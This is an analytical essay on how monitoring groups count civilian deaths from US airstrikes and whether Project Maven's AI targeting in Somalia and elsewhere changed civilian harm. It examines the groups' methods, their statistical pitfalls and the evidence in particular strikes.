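| New America | 366–599 | 3–9 | 57–65 |
| Long War Journal | 435 | 30 | 30 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 473–663 | 68–154 | 52–146 |
| Grut and Shah's recount | 456–661 | 72–155 | no later count |

The groups nearly agreed on how many people had died but disagreed about how many of them were civilians. New America's minimum count of civilian deaths then rose from 3 to 57 in less than a year, although the strikes were long over. Singh thinks some of the groups probably corrected their data after the Columbia study pointed out errors.

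Much of the original gap comes from one strike on 17 March 2011, which killed dozens of people. Grut and Shah found strong evidence that at least 24 of them were civilians. Their sources included named residents, court documents and the Bureau's fieldwork. New America listed only officials as the original sources and used its "unknown" category for this strike.

The requirement of two reports favoured the official version, though it sounds cautious. Several news agencies would quote the same anonymous official, while perhaps one newspaper would find a relative of the dead. The official's claim then met the requirement and the relative's did not, although each came from one source.

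The Long War Journal's lower figure had other causes. For a strike on 15 June, it used an early report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that five militants had died. It did not use Dawn's report two days later, which identified four civilians. Roggio told Grut and Shah that he was mainly interested in whom the United States was targeting and where. The Bureau concentrated on civilian deaths, read more sources and sent researchers to Waziristan, where almost all the strikes took place.

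Grut and Shah considered the Bureau's count of civilians the soundest of the three, and their own was close to it. But the two counts weren't independent, because the clinic used the Bureau's sources and fieldwork, and each side changed some of its figures after discussing them with the other. The recount is good evidence that the two Washington groups missed civilian deaths that the press had credibly reported. Grut and Shah acknowledge that it can't establish how many civilians died.

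Estimates of civilian deaths in Somalia show how much the choice of sources matters. Airwars took over the Bureau's records and spent nine months reviewing the campaign there. The Bureau had estimated 10 to 58 civilian deaths since 2007, and Airwars (2020) raised the range to 71 to 139. Its researchers added many hundreds of sources, mostly local Somali media and social media, as well as documents released under freedom of information law. They also looked more closely at ground raids, so part of the increase comes from a wider scope. The number of attacks the United States had acknowledged rose by 40 percent to 204, according to The Intercept (2020).

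New America's figures for Somalia are lower, but they cover shorter periods. It counted 2 to 18 civilian casualties between 2017 and October 2019, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019). Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) puts New America's count for the 219 strikes of President Trump's first term at 6 to 31 civilian deaths. The Long War Journal, which pays more attention to targets, counted 132 strikes in 2025 and attributed at least 77 to the campaign against Islamic State and 54 to the one against al-Shabaab.

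### Attributing strikes in Somalia

On 18 March 2024 a drone strike outside Mogadishu reportedly killed more than 20 people, including children. Africa Command denied involvement, and security sources told the Washington Post that the drone was Turkish. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* (2024) used the case to warn that Airwars was probably counting other countries' strikes as American.

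Airwars's total of declared and alleged US strikes rose from 20 in 2022 to 47 in 2023. Almost all of the increase was in alleged strikes, which rose from 7 to 32, while declared strikes rose from 13 to 15. In at least 13 of the alleged cases, no source directly blamed the United States. Somali officials had thanked or mentioned "international partners", and Airwars inferred a possible American role because the phrase had referred to the United States in the past. By 2023 it could also mean Turkey. In one case, on 10 September, a source identified the drones as Turkish-made TB2s, but Airwars listed only US forces as the suspected attacker. Africa Command told New America that it had carried out no strikes that day.

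Emily Tripp, the director of Airwars, replied that the broad rule was deliberate. Airwars collects incidents that might involve the United States, asks Africa Command to clarify its role, and regards the list as a starting point for others. In August 2024 Airwars added the category "International Forces (Unknown)". This helps, but strikes in that category still carry codes from Airwars's US series, so a careless user could count them as American.

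A narrow rule could miss American strikes, because the United States has hidden them before. Leaked diplomatic cables showed that the Obama administration had told Yemen's government to take credit for American attacks. Airwars therefore lists some strikes in Yemen as possibly American even when no source mentions the United States, for example when a missile precisely hit a moving vehicle at night, which Yemen's air force probably couldn't do. In Somalia, the CIA neither confirms nor denies its strikes, so a denial from Africa Command doesn't rule out an American attack.

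The problem has grown since New America's warning. The United Arab Emirates also carried out strikes in Puntland, in the north-east, during 2025. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, cites a Guardian investigation that found a covert joint American and Emirati drone campaign there. He adds that in 2025 Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments. A list of declared strikes is only as complete as the command's announcements, and New America's *Half a Year Without a Strike on ISIS-Somalia?* asks whether its numbers can be trusted.

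New America is right that the 47 strikes counted for 2023 don't show that the American campaign more than doubled. The declared strikes are a better guide to the trend, though they need a warning about covert ones. Airwars's longer list is more useful for finding attacks that Washington should explain, because a wrong lead does less harm there than a missing one. But treating every lead as an American strike and then comparing the total with another year's would be a mistake. New America also points out that a loose rule for attributing strikes may help the real attackers, who could spread claims of American strikes to cover their own.

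### Deaths that no one records

The Bureau admits that it notably undercounted US airstrikes in Afghanistan, because most never reached the news. Even large strikes can go almost unreported. A strike in a remote area of Pakistan on 26 October 2011 killed between 13 and 22 people, but reports appeared only two days later, after the wounded had reached a hospital. New America missed it until Grut and Shah pointed it out.

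Some deaths are reported but then left out of totals or news stories. A Pakistani newspaper wrote that a second strike on 22 August 2011 had killed an Arab family. The Bureau recorded the claim but left it out of its totals because no other source confirmed it. Grut and Shah thought this reasonable, while accepting that a real family might have gone uncounted. When international outlets rely on several local reporters and only one finds civilian deaths, editors usually omit them.

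Airwars also has a backlog of incidents that its researchers have identified but not yet fully assessed, and its *Source Library* contains sources for them (Airwars, *Source Library Explanatory Note*, 2026). A drop in its counts for the most recent months may therefore mean only that the assessments aren't finished.

With two suitable lists of names, statisticians can estimate how many deaths neither list contains. Here is an invented example. Two groups separately record the victims of the same bombardment. List A has 60 names, list B has 50, and 30 people are on both, so together the lists name 80 people. List B contains 30 of the 60 people on list A, or half of them. If group B was just as good at finding the rest of the dead, its 50 names are half of everyone who died. The estimated total is therefore:

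60 × 50 / 30 = 100

About 20 people died without appearing on either list.

The estimate is too low if one group copies names from the other, because copying makes that group seem better at finding victims than it is. Suppose group B copies ten names from list A that it hadn't found itself. List B now has 60 names, 40 of them shared, and the formula gives 60 × 60 / 40 = 90. If group B copies all 30 names it had missed, list B has 80 names, 60 of them shared, and the estimate falls to 80. This implies that the lists are complete, although 20 victims are on neither list.

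Lists can overlap too much even when nobody copies. Suppose 50 people die in a town and 50 in remote villages, and each group independently finds 80 percent of the town deaths but only 20 percent of the village deaths. Each list has 50 names, and they share about 34, so the formula gives about 74 deaths instead of 100. Poor matching raises the estimate. In the first example, if researchers miss five of the 30 shared names because of different spellings, the estimate rises from 100 to 120.

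The drone databases are a bad fit for this method. Much of the news from Pakistan came from the same few local reporters, the Bureau sometimes cited the Long War Journal, and Airwars inherited the Bureau's records. These links would probably make the estimate too low. The method also requires names, or enough other details to match people across lists, and the Bureau had names for fewer than a third of the more than 3,000 people reported killed in the covert attacks it studied. A mortuary register and a separate household survey would work better, if both covered the same area and dates.

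### Minimums, maximums and midpoints

A minimum lets an analyst write that reports meeting a group's rules describe at least that many civilian deaths. It is usually the safest figure to quote, and the Bureau uses only minimums in its charts. But it can be too high if the group has counted someone twice or blamed the wrong country, and a minimum of zero doesn't mean nobody died. A low count in a place with little reporting may mean only that the harm was hard to measure, as The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* argues.

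The maximum in a casualty range is the death toll if the largest credible reports are all correct. The true toll can be higher because the range includes only reported deaths. For Somalia, an accurate summary is therefore that Airwars found confirmed or fair reports of 91 to 167 civilian deaths, while "up to 167 civilians died" is misleading.

The midpoint of a range of reported civilian deaths is convenient for a graph, but it is the most likely number only if there is some reason to think the errors are about equal in both directions. A range of press reports provides no such reason. Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* (2016) lists New America's low, high and average civilian deaths for each year, and gives 2009 as 98, 108 and 103. That range is narrow, so the choice of number matters little. For the strike of 7 January 2011, the range is zero to six civilians and the midpoint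 is three. The sources disagreed about whether the dead were civilians or militants, so three matches neither account.

Percentages need even more care. Singh calculated from the Columbia recount that 11 to 34 percent of those killed in 2011 were civilians. The 34 percent figure divides the largest number of civilians, 155, by the smallest total, 456. That leaves 301 militants, fewer than the recount's own minimum of 330, so 155 and 456 can't both be right.

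Singh also suggested looking at where the groups' ranges overlap. For 2011, leaving out the Long War Journal, the overlap is a civilian share of roughly 11 to 17 percent. Figures in this range are compatible with several sets of rules, but the overlap isn't a better estimate of the truth, because all the groups relied on much of the same reporting and could have missed the same deaths.

Comparisons between two periods are most reliable when the counting rules and sources stay the same. An analyst should also check whether the minimum and maximum counts change in the same direction. Shabibi's comparison of Somalia before and after Maven depends on this kind of data.

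## What before-and-after comparisons can show about AI

Project Maven's computer-vision software reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars's records for the two years before the software arrived with those for the two years after. Airwars and The Intercept jointly published the result in November 2026, and The Intercept's headline was *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

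The headline is accurate. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the article, Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the earlier period, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the later one. The share of strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians rose from about 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

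Shabibi doesn't claim that the software caused the extra deaths, though many readers will take the headline that way. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Somalia was still a sensible place to look, because the Pentagon trained Maven's first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, also told the journalist Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile wars.

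### More strikes and more deaths per strike

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm (estimated from the ratios) | about 9 | about 31 |

Deaths tripled mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. At the earlier rate, the later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

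153 × 25 / 64 ≈ 60

About 35 of the 54 additional deaths are therefore attributable to the larger number of strikes, and about 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. The split depends somewhat on the method, but the number of strikes matters more either way. At the later rate, the 64 earlier strikes would have killed 33 people, eight more than they did, so eight of the additional deaths would be attributable to the higher rate and 46 to the number of strikes.

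The rise in the share of harmful strikes could easily be chance. Whether a strike harms civilians depends partly on luck, such as whether a family happens to walk past, so the share would differ between two periods even if the targeting stayed the same. The standard error measures how large such differences usually are. With 9 harmful strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, the calculation is:

difference = 0.203 − 0.141 = 0.062

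standard error = √(0.141 × 0.859 / 64 + 0.203 × 0.797 / 153) ≈ 0.054

The difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. Researchers usually want about two before they dismiss chance as an explanation, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17. "More than 1 in 5" could mean a slightly higher count, but even 34 harmful strikes in the later period would make the difference only 1.5 standard errors. The formula also assumes that strikes are independent, but strikes in the same battle are not, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

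The figure for deaths per strike is no more reliable. Only about nine strikes account for the 25 earlier deaths, so a single missile on a crowded house could change the average a lot. The harmful strikes don't seem to have become deadlier, averaging roughly 2.8 deaths each before Maven and 2.5 after. But chance can't explain the increase from 64 strikes to 153. The United States, or someone local sources took for the United States, was attacking far more often.

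### What the two totals include

The minimums for the four years add up to 104 deaths. Airwars gives a minimum of 91 for all the deaths since 2007 that it grades as confirmed or fair. Unless Airwars has revised its records, Shabibi's totals must include deaths with weaker evidence. Including them is reasonable, but the count of weakly documented deaths is the most likely to depend on how hard people looked for them.

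The effort put into investigating strikes changed over the period. In March 2019 Amnesty International published a forensic investigation of five airstrikes that had killed 14 people (The Intercept, 2019), and Airwars later reviewed the whole campaign. More attention could raise the later count even if the strikes didn't change, but it could also raise the earlier count because investigators look back at old cases. It is therefore hard to say which way the bias goes.

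The strike totals are also uncertain. According to DeCamp in *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year* (2026), Africa Command's annual record before 2025 was 63 strikes, set in 2019. It therefore declared at most 126 strikes in 2018 and 2019 together. Airwars counts 153 for almost the same two years, so the command probably never claimed a couple of dozen or more of them, and some of those may not have been American.

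Using official data instead would make the comparison meaningless. The Intercept reported that in early 2020 Africa Command still maintained that its strikes in Somalia had killed only two civilians, a woman and a child in April 2018. With those figures, the comparison would show civilian deaths rising from zero to two.

Counting only civilians also leaves out some of the worst mistakes. On 28 September 2016, in the earlier period, a US strike killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. The count of 25 deaths presumably excludes them because they were not civilians. A comparison meant to test whether Maven helped US forces recognise whom they were attacking should include that strike. Adding 22 deaths would raise the earlier rate to 0.73 per strike, well above the later one.

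### Other changes in the same years

Shabibi names three developments besides Maven that may have raised the toll. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes, his administration let officers lower in the chain of command approve them, and the military relied more on private contractors.

The change in the rules is the strongest rival explanation. Strikes in Somalia had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. In March 2017, about nine months before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", where that standard no longer applied. Looser rules could explain both parts of the calculation, since they allow more strikes and riskier ones. Approval at a lower level could have the same effects, because it removes people who might have refused. The contractors are a weaker explanation. They might matter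 if they watched drone video with less training or supervision than soldiers, but without figures on how many there were and what they did, this is a guess.

Strikes were also becoming more frequent before the software arrived. The War Horse, an American newsroom that covers the military, reports that Airwars counted 19 strikes in 2016, which would place roughly 45 of the 64 earlier strikes in 2017. The annual number had therefore more than doubled by the time Maven reached Baledogle, and it grew more slowly afterwards, to an average of about 76. In 2016 the Obama administration had started to allow strikes in defence of African troops fighting al-Shabaab, which killed as many as 141 Kenyan soldiers at a single base in January of that year.

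Most of the 25 earlier deaths may also date from 2017. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted only four to six civilian deaths in Somalia, Yemen and Pakistan combined in 2016, according to a report in the Airwars archive. However, Airwars later found deaths in Somalia that the Bureau had missed.

Splitting the four years into three periods, at March 2017 and December 2017, would be more informative than comparing two totals. Maven would be a poor explanation if harm per strike jumped in spring 2017 and then stayed level, and a better one if it jumped only in early 2018. But the middle period would contain perhaps 40 strikes, with only a handful of harmful ones, too few to distinguish between these patterns.

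Since then, the number of strikes has changed more with the president than with the software in use. Africa Command's annual count never exceeded its 2019 record of 63 while Joe Biden was president, although Maven was spreading through the US military. The count reached 124 in 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term.

None of this rules out Maven as a cause of the deaths. Its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up decisions. If it found people whom analysts would otherwise have missed, it helped cause the deaths in those extra strikes, however careful each strike was. It would therefore be wrong to blame policy for the 35 deaths associated with the increase in strikes and AI for the other 19, because Maven and looser rules could each have contributed to both groups.

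Manson's reporting on the early models makes a large effect less likely, at least at first. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, quotes Shabibi's article, which put the models' detection accuracy "below 30 percent" in new terrain. At times it was under 10 percent. Models trained on Somali footage may have done better in Somalia, but analysts who watch a tool fail most of the time will probably stop relying on it, so it would seldom help or mislead them.

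### Did AI reduce harm, increase it, or neither?

Shabibi's article states that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somalia data support that statement, but they don't support the claim that AI increased harm. Showing that Maven reduced or increased harm would require knowing how many civilians would have died without it, which nobody knows.

If the looser rules alone would have raised the toll to 0.70 deaths per strike, Maven would have prevented about 28 deaths over the 153 strikes. If the rules alone would have raised it only to 0.45, Maven would have added about ten. Airwars would have recorded 79 deaths in both cases.

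People who say the software protects civilians should have to show that it does, especially since they and the military have the best data. The passages Bot Mutiny quotes from Palantir's reply to Shabibi contain no such evidence. A spokesperson called the company's "superior technology" critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians, and said the US military was better prepared to win wars in a "responsible, precise" way. On the day the analysis appeared, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described civilian protection as a focus of the company's new message to Washington. Palantir took over from Google only after the software had reached Baledogle, so even good results for its current platform would reveal little about those early models.

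There are plausible arguments on both sides. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the advocacy group CIVIC says AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties. Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* objects that developers have optimised these systems to recognise patterns and nominate targets, not to limit harm. The objection fits what is public about Maven's early purpose, but it concerns the designers' aims, and a system built to find trucks might still help an analyst notice a civilian bus.

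### A stricter rule in Pakistan

*Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) used a more careful version of the before-and-after method to study American drone strikes in Pakistan. It examined whether civilian deaths fell when the Obama administration began to require near certainty that a strike would harm no civilians, the standard that Trump later lifted in parts of Somalia.

The paper's stated sample is 351 strikes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database, but its summary table covers 430. According to the table, US drones killed 607 civilians in 263 strikes before July 2011 (2.3 per strike) and 90 in 167 strikes afterwards (about 0.5 per strike). These figures use the midpoint of each range of reported deaths.

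A fall this large could be part of a trend that had already begun, so Raman and colleagues looked at civilian deaths month by month. They fitted one straight line to the months before the rule and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the two lines at the time of the change. Economists call this a regression discontinuity in time. If deaths had been falling steadily all along, the lines would meet. Using 22 months on each side, they found a gap of about 12 deaths a month. They found no sudden change in the number of strikes, the number of militants killed or the weather, which makes some rival explanations, such as a pause in the campaign, less likely.

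The result is still weaker than it looks, because the date separating "before" from "after" came partly from the data. President Obama announced the standard in May 2013, but officials had begun to apply it earlier, and nobody outside the government knew exactly when. Raman and colleagues settled on July 2011 after interviewing former officials and running a statistical test for the point at which the data changed. A search for the sharpest drop in fluctuating data will find one even if the standard had no effect.

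The estimate also depends on the number of months included. With 48 months on each side, the gap shrinks to between eight and ten deaths. On the study's most cautious test, a gap this large would occur without any real change about 7 percent of the time for the shorter period and 14 percent for the longer one. The method gives the most weight to months close to the cutoff, so the strike of 17 March 2011, which killed at least two dozen civilians, probably influences the result strongly. When Raman and colleagues analysed strikes one by one instead of by month, they found no significant jump.

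The paper also lacked the data to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan, where the rule didn't apply, so other changes around 2011 remain possible causes of the drop in civilian deaths. The United States had already killed many of the most dangerous people on its list by then, and the others may have changed their habits. The paper's estimate that the rule saved 320 civilians assumes that strikes after July 2011 would otherwise have killed civilians as earlier strikes under Obama had, so the estimate is no more reliable than the rest of the analysis.

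Even so, the rule probably did some good, since deaths per strike fell by about three-quarters and officials described a real change in how they approved attacks. That strengthens the case that lifting the rule raised the toll in Somalia. But the Pakistan case also shows how hard it would be to detect Maven's effect in Somalia. Pakistan had several times as many civilian deaths, a much larger change and 104 months of data, and the rule's effect there is still uncertain.

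### Drones and manned aircraft in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis avoided the problem of conditions changing over time by comparing drones with manned aircraft in the same war. He worked on a classified study for a US military analysis group, using internal records of air attacks in Afghanistan. Geographical Imaginations (2013), a geographer's blog, gives the period as mid-2010 to mid-2011. In Just Security's *Hidden Negligence*, Lewis recalls finding that drones were ten times more likely than manned aircraft to cause civilian harm.

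This surprised people who thought of drones as unusually precise. According to the public summary, quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*, the number of civilian casualties per incident was about the same for drones and manned aircraft. An engagement is any attack, and an incident appears to mean one that harms civilians. As an invented example, if 1 percent of attacks by manned aircraft and 10 percent of attacks by drones harm civilians, and a harmful attack causes three casualties on average, then manned aircraft cause 30 casualties per 1,000 attacks and drones cause 300. A list of harmful incidents would not show this difference, because the incidents look equally bad for both. An analyst also needs records of the attacks that harmed no civilians, and the military has far better records of those than outsiders do.

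Both kinds of aircraft operated in the same country in the same year, so a change in the general rules or in the fighting can't easily explain a tenfold difference. Different missions might explain it. If commanders used drones mainly to hunt individuals in villages and jets mainly to support troops in open country, the drones would have harmed more civilians even if their crews were equally careful. The public summary isn't detailed enough to judge how far Lewis allowed for this. Drone strikes also increased sharply that year, which may have strained the people running them.

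Lewis had detailed knowledge of how individual attacks went wrong, which the Somalia and Pakistan analyses lack. He attributes much of the difference to failures of communication. Drone operations involve many people in different places, and too often someone had information that would have stopped the attack, but it never reached the person approving it. Operators also tended to zoom in before firing and lost sight of people approaching the target. US forces dealt with this by having them zoom out just before the attack, or by getting a second view from another aircraft or someone on the ground. These specific explanations make it more believable that the way the military used drones caused at least part of the harm. Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones* similarly concludes that how a force trains, plans and learns from casualties matters more than the aircraft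 alone.

The same article criticises a later report by Lewis, and the criticism also applies to Somalia. That report found that drone strikes were more likely to harm civilians in Pakistan than in Afghanistan. But it combined several years, and in 2013 civilian deaths in Pakistan fell almost to zero while civilian deaths from drones in Afghanistan reportedly rose steeply. The result depends on which years an analyst chooses, and Shabibi's two-year periods are one of several possible choices.

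The tenfold figure is about drones, not AI, so it isn't evidence against Maven. It does show that internal records can reveal a large difference between two ways of attacking, and that a technology with a reputation for precision can do worse than the one it replaces.

### Data that would isolate AI's effect

An analyst would need a record of every strike in a campaign, including those that harmed nobody. For each strike, it would have to show whether staff saw Maven's output before the decision, which version of the model they used, what it flagged, and whether a person had already found the target without it. It would also have to include how long military analysts spent checking, the rules in force, the rank of the person who approved the attack, the weapon, and whether the strike was planned or hasty. Otherwise the analyst might credit or blame the software for a difference caused by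 urgent strikes in crowded towns.

A study limited to completed strikes would miss some of AI's benefits and errors. If Maven shows an analyst children near a building and the commander cancels the strike, no casualty database will record the benefit. The public also won't hear about it if Maven wrongly flags a farm vehicle and an analyst catches the error.

The people who assess civilian harm should not know whether a strike used AI, since this might influence how thoroughly they investigate. They should also use the same sources and standards for every strike. Those sources should include more than drone footage, because an assessment based on footage alone could repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

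With such records, the most practical design would use the software's gradual introduction. Suppose one unit received Maven in January and a similar unit in the same war received it in July. An analyst could compare how harm per strike changed in the two units between the previous autumn and the spring. A change in the rules would affect both units, while the arrival of Maven would affect only the first. Raman and colleagues wanted to make this kind of comparison with Afghanistan. It works only if the units have similar missions and commanders didn't give the software first to the unit with the hardest targets.

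The military could also run experiments without attacking anyone. It could show analysts footage from past cases where the truth is now known, choose at random who sees the software's labels, and count how often each group mistakes civilians for fighters. The random assignment would rule out most of the rival explanations. But analysts in an exercise don't face the pressure of a real operation, so the results would be a better guide to how well analysts recognise what they see than to how many civilians die.

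A study would need about 680 strikes with the software and 680 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a real rise in the share of strikes that are harmful from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5. Shabibi had 217 strikes in total.

The air war against Iran included easily enough US strikes for a comparison, but *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported nearly all 13,500 of them. That leaves almost no comparison group. An analyst could still compare targets that Maven found first with targets that people found first, or quick approvals with slow ones. Those comparisons would give evidence about which ways of using Maven are safer, but not about what would have happened without it.

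Researchers now have more strikes in Somalia to study but less information about them. Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. With the 124 in 2025, that is more than Airwars recorded in the four years Shabibi examined. However, the command no longer publishes casualty estimates with its announcements. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon has also scrapped a records database.

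## Establishing whether AI was used in a strike

Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't requires sorting them into two groups, which nobody outside the military can do at present. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven aided is still classified, according to Shabibi. Reporters can't easily obtain it, because *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. Even someone with full access would have to decide what counts as using AI before sorting the strikes.

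### Four meanings of "AI-supported"

Suppose US aircraft destroy the warehouse where trucks had been stopping at night. A news report that AI supported the attack could be based on any of four claims.

| Claim | In the warehouse case | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The software was available | The command had Maven running that night | Contracts and official statements |
| The software produced this target | A model labelled the trucks, and staff opened a target file because of the label | The stored detection, with its time and the model version |
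| A person relied on the output | An analyst accepted the label without examining the footage | Screen logs, time spent on the check, interviews |
| The strike would not have happened without it | No analyst, informant or intercept would have pointed to the warehouse in time | Other intelligence in the file, or a test in which analysts watch the footage without labels |

Each claim is harder to prove than the one above it, and proving one doesn't prove the next. For example, an analyst may have relied entirely on the label, but if an informant had already named the warehouse, the strike would probably have happened anyway. All four claims can also be true of a strike in which the software made no mistake.

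Investigators can easily prove that a command had Maven, but they learn little from doing so, because Maven supported nearly all US strikes in the Iran war. Finding that Maven was absent is more useful. Kraus reports that it played no part in the 2021 Kabul strike, so nobody can blame it for the ten deaths there.

AI may also be used in some steps of a strike and not others. In Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson describes a decision process with people at six points. With the Maven Smart System, computers replaced people at three of those points, and a person only supervised at one. Her account dates from 2023 and 2024, so the division of work between people and computers has probably changed since.

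Official vocabulary makes it harder to establish whether AI was used in a strike. Central Command told Manson that it uses AI to generate "points of interest". In NPR's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), she explains that this is military language for everything before the decision to target. An official who reserves the word "targeting" for that decision could truthfully deny that AI did any targeting in a strike that began with an AI detection. Language models raise a similar problem. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson says that they speed up decisions but don't find the targets. If a commander approves a strike after reading a summary that Claude wrote, the commander has relied on AI even though AI didn't produce the target.

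### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft hit more than 85 targets at seven facilities in Iraq and Syria. The strikes were retaliation for a drone attack in Jordan that had killed three American service members. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a 20-year-old construction student named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi heard the noise and stepped out of his house. According to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), a missile destroyed the car next to him.

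Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, gave Bloomberg an interview. *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* reported, citing Moore, that Maven's algorithms had "helped to narrow down" the targets for those strikes. It was the strongest public confirmation until then that the US military had bombed targets AI helped to find. Moore's quoted words were more general: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats". Moore added that Maven helped find possible targets but didn't verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI.

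This is good evidence that Maven was available and contributed to the wave of strikes as a whole, but it doesn't show that Maven found every target. Planners may have known about some of the militia bases for years. An unnamed American official also said that the aircraft had hit a few "dynamic targets" that appeared as the mission began, according to statements from that night collected in Airwars's assessment of the al-Qaim strike. Moore may not have been referring to those targets.

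The military's admission came in stages. In December 2024 the US-led coalition accepted that it had probably killed two civilians that day, but Airwars points out that it didn't specify whether they died in Iraq or Syria. In July 2025 the Department of Defense confirmed the death of one man and said that it had contacted his family. Airwars then found al-Rawi's relatives online and obtained their condolence letter. The letter names him, which makes the identification solid, but it doesn't include the missile's intended target. Airwars is still less certain than the military that he was a civilian. It counts him only in its maximum toll because one Facebook post lists him among a militia brigade's dead.

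For Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reporters asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had taken place and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described. The command also said it had found no errors in the analysts' vetting or the collateral damage estimate.

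These answers are compatible only if the first one means very little, because investigators who don't look for AI won't find signs of it. Airwars has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, told The Independent that the second answer implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments and can't trace the intelligence behind a strike.

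Dorsey may be right, but a less alarming possibility is that the command has a complete file on the strike and only lacks a list of the 85 strikes Moore meant. In that case, someone could check the file for a Maven detection. The command gave the reporters no sign that anyone had tried.

The public evidence therefore doesn't establish that Maven produced the target in al-Qaim, that anyone relied on it, or that the strike depended on it. Airwars and The Independent describe al-Rawi as apparently the first civilian any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike. That description is fair if "AI-assisted" means that AI helped prepare the wave of attacks, but it remains unproven that AI picked out the target that led to his death.

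Finding a Maven detection in the file still wouldn't show that Maven was at fault. Nobody has suggested that the software misidentified al-Rawi as a fighter. Local people told Reuters that armed groups stored large amounts of weapons in the neighbourhood, and both they and US forces attributed some of the damage to secondary explosions. If a model correctly found a weapons store, al-Rawi's safety depended on whether staff knew how close people lived to it and which weapon they chose. People were probably still choosing the weapon. Moore told Bloomberg that in exercises in late 2023, an AI recommendation engine "frequently fell short" of humans at proposing weapons and the order of attack.

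American intelligence already records some of the missing information. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described a template that the agency puts around intelligence products made without human hands. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the template carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) and a matrix showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product, or both. Software fills in the label.

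The label shows that recording AI's role is technically possible. Manson has heard a similar argument for the Maven Smart System, in which every piece of data carries a tag that someone could follow later. But Whitworth announced the label 16 months after al-Rawi's death, and it applies to finished intelligence products, not to every box on an analyst's map. It also can't show whether a targeting officer trusted the product, which is one reason some proposals would have armed forces log AI use for each strike.

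### The van at Barisha

The evidence of AI use is much better for the van that US helicopters attacked during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound. Most American surveillance was pointed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven detected the van, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

If Manson's account is accurate, Maven was available and produced the detection. The order of events suggests that the commander relied on it, though the helicopter crew must have seen the van for themselves before firing. It is harder to say whether the attack would have happened without Maven. The van was on a road near the raid and, according to the military, moving closer. Someone might have noticed it a minute later and reacted the same way, or it might have driven past.

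The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. The dispute is about how people interpreted it. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days afterwards that the van had "displayed hostile intent", according to NPR. A military spokesman later told NPR that the van had accelerated towards a helicopter, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. The military classed them as enemy combatants on that basis, although they hadn't fired and it had found no evidence that they were armed.

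Barakat, the survivor, said he and his friends were taking the shortest route to his village, didn't know about the raid, and fled because they were under attack. Dana Pittard, a retired American general, thought the troops were justified in protecting themselves but found the Syrians' behaviour understandable. Both could be true, since men running from a helicopter at night look much the same whether they are fighters or farm workers.

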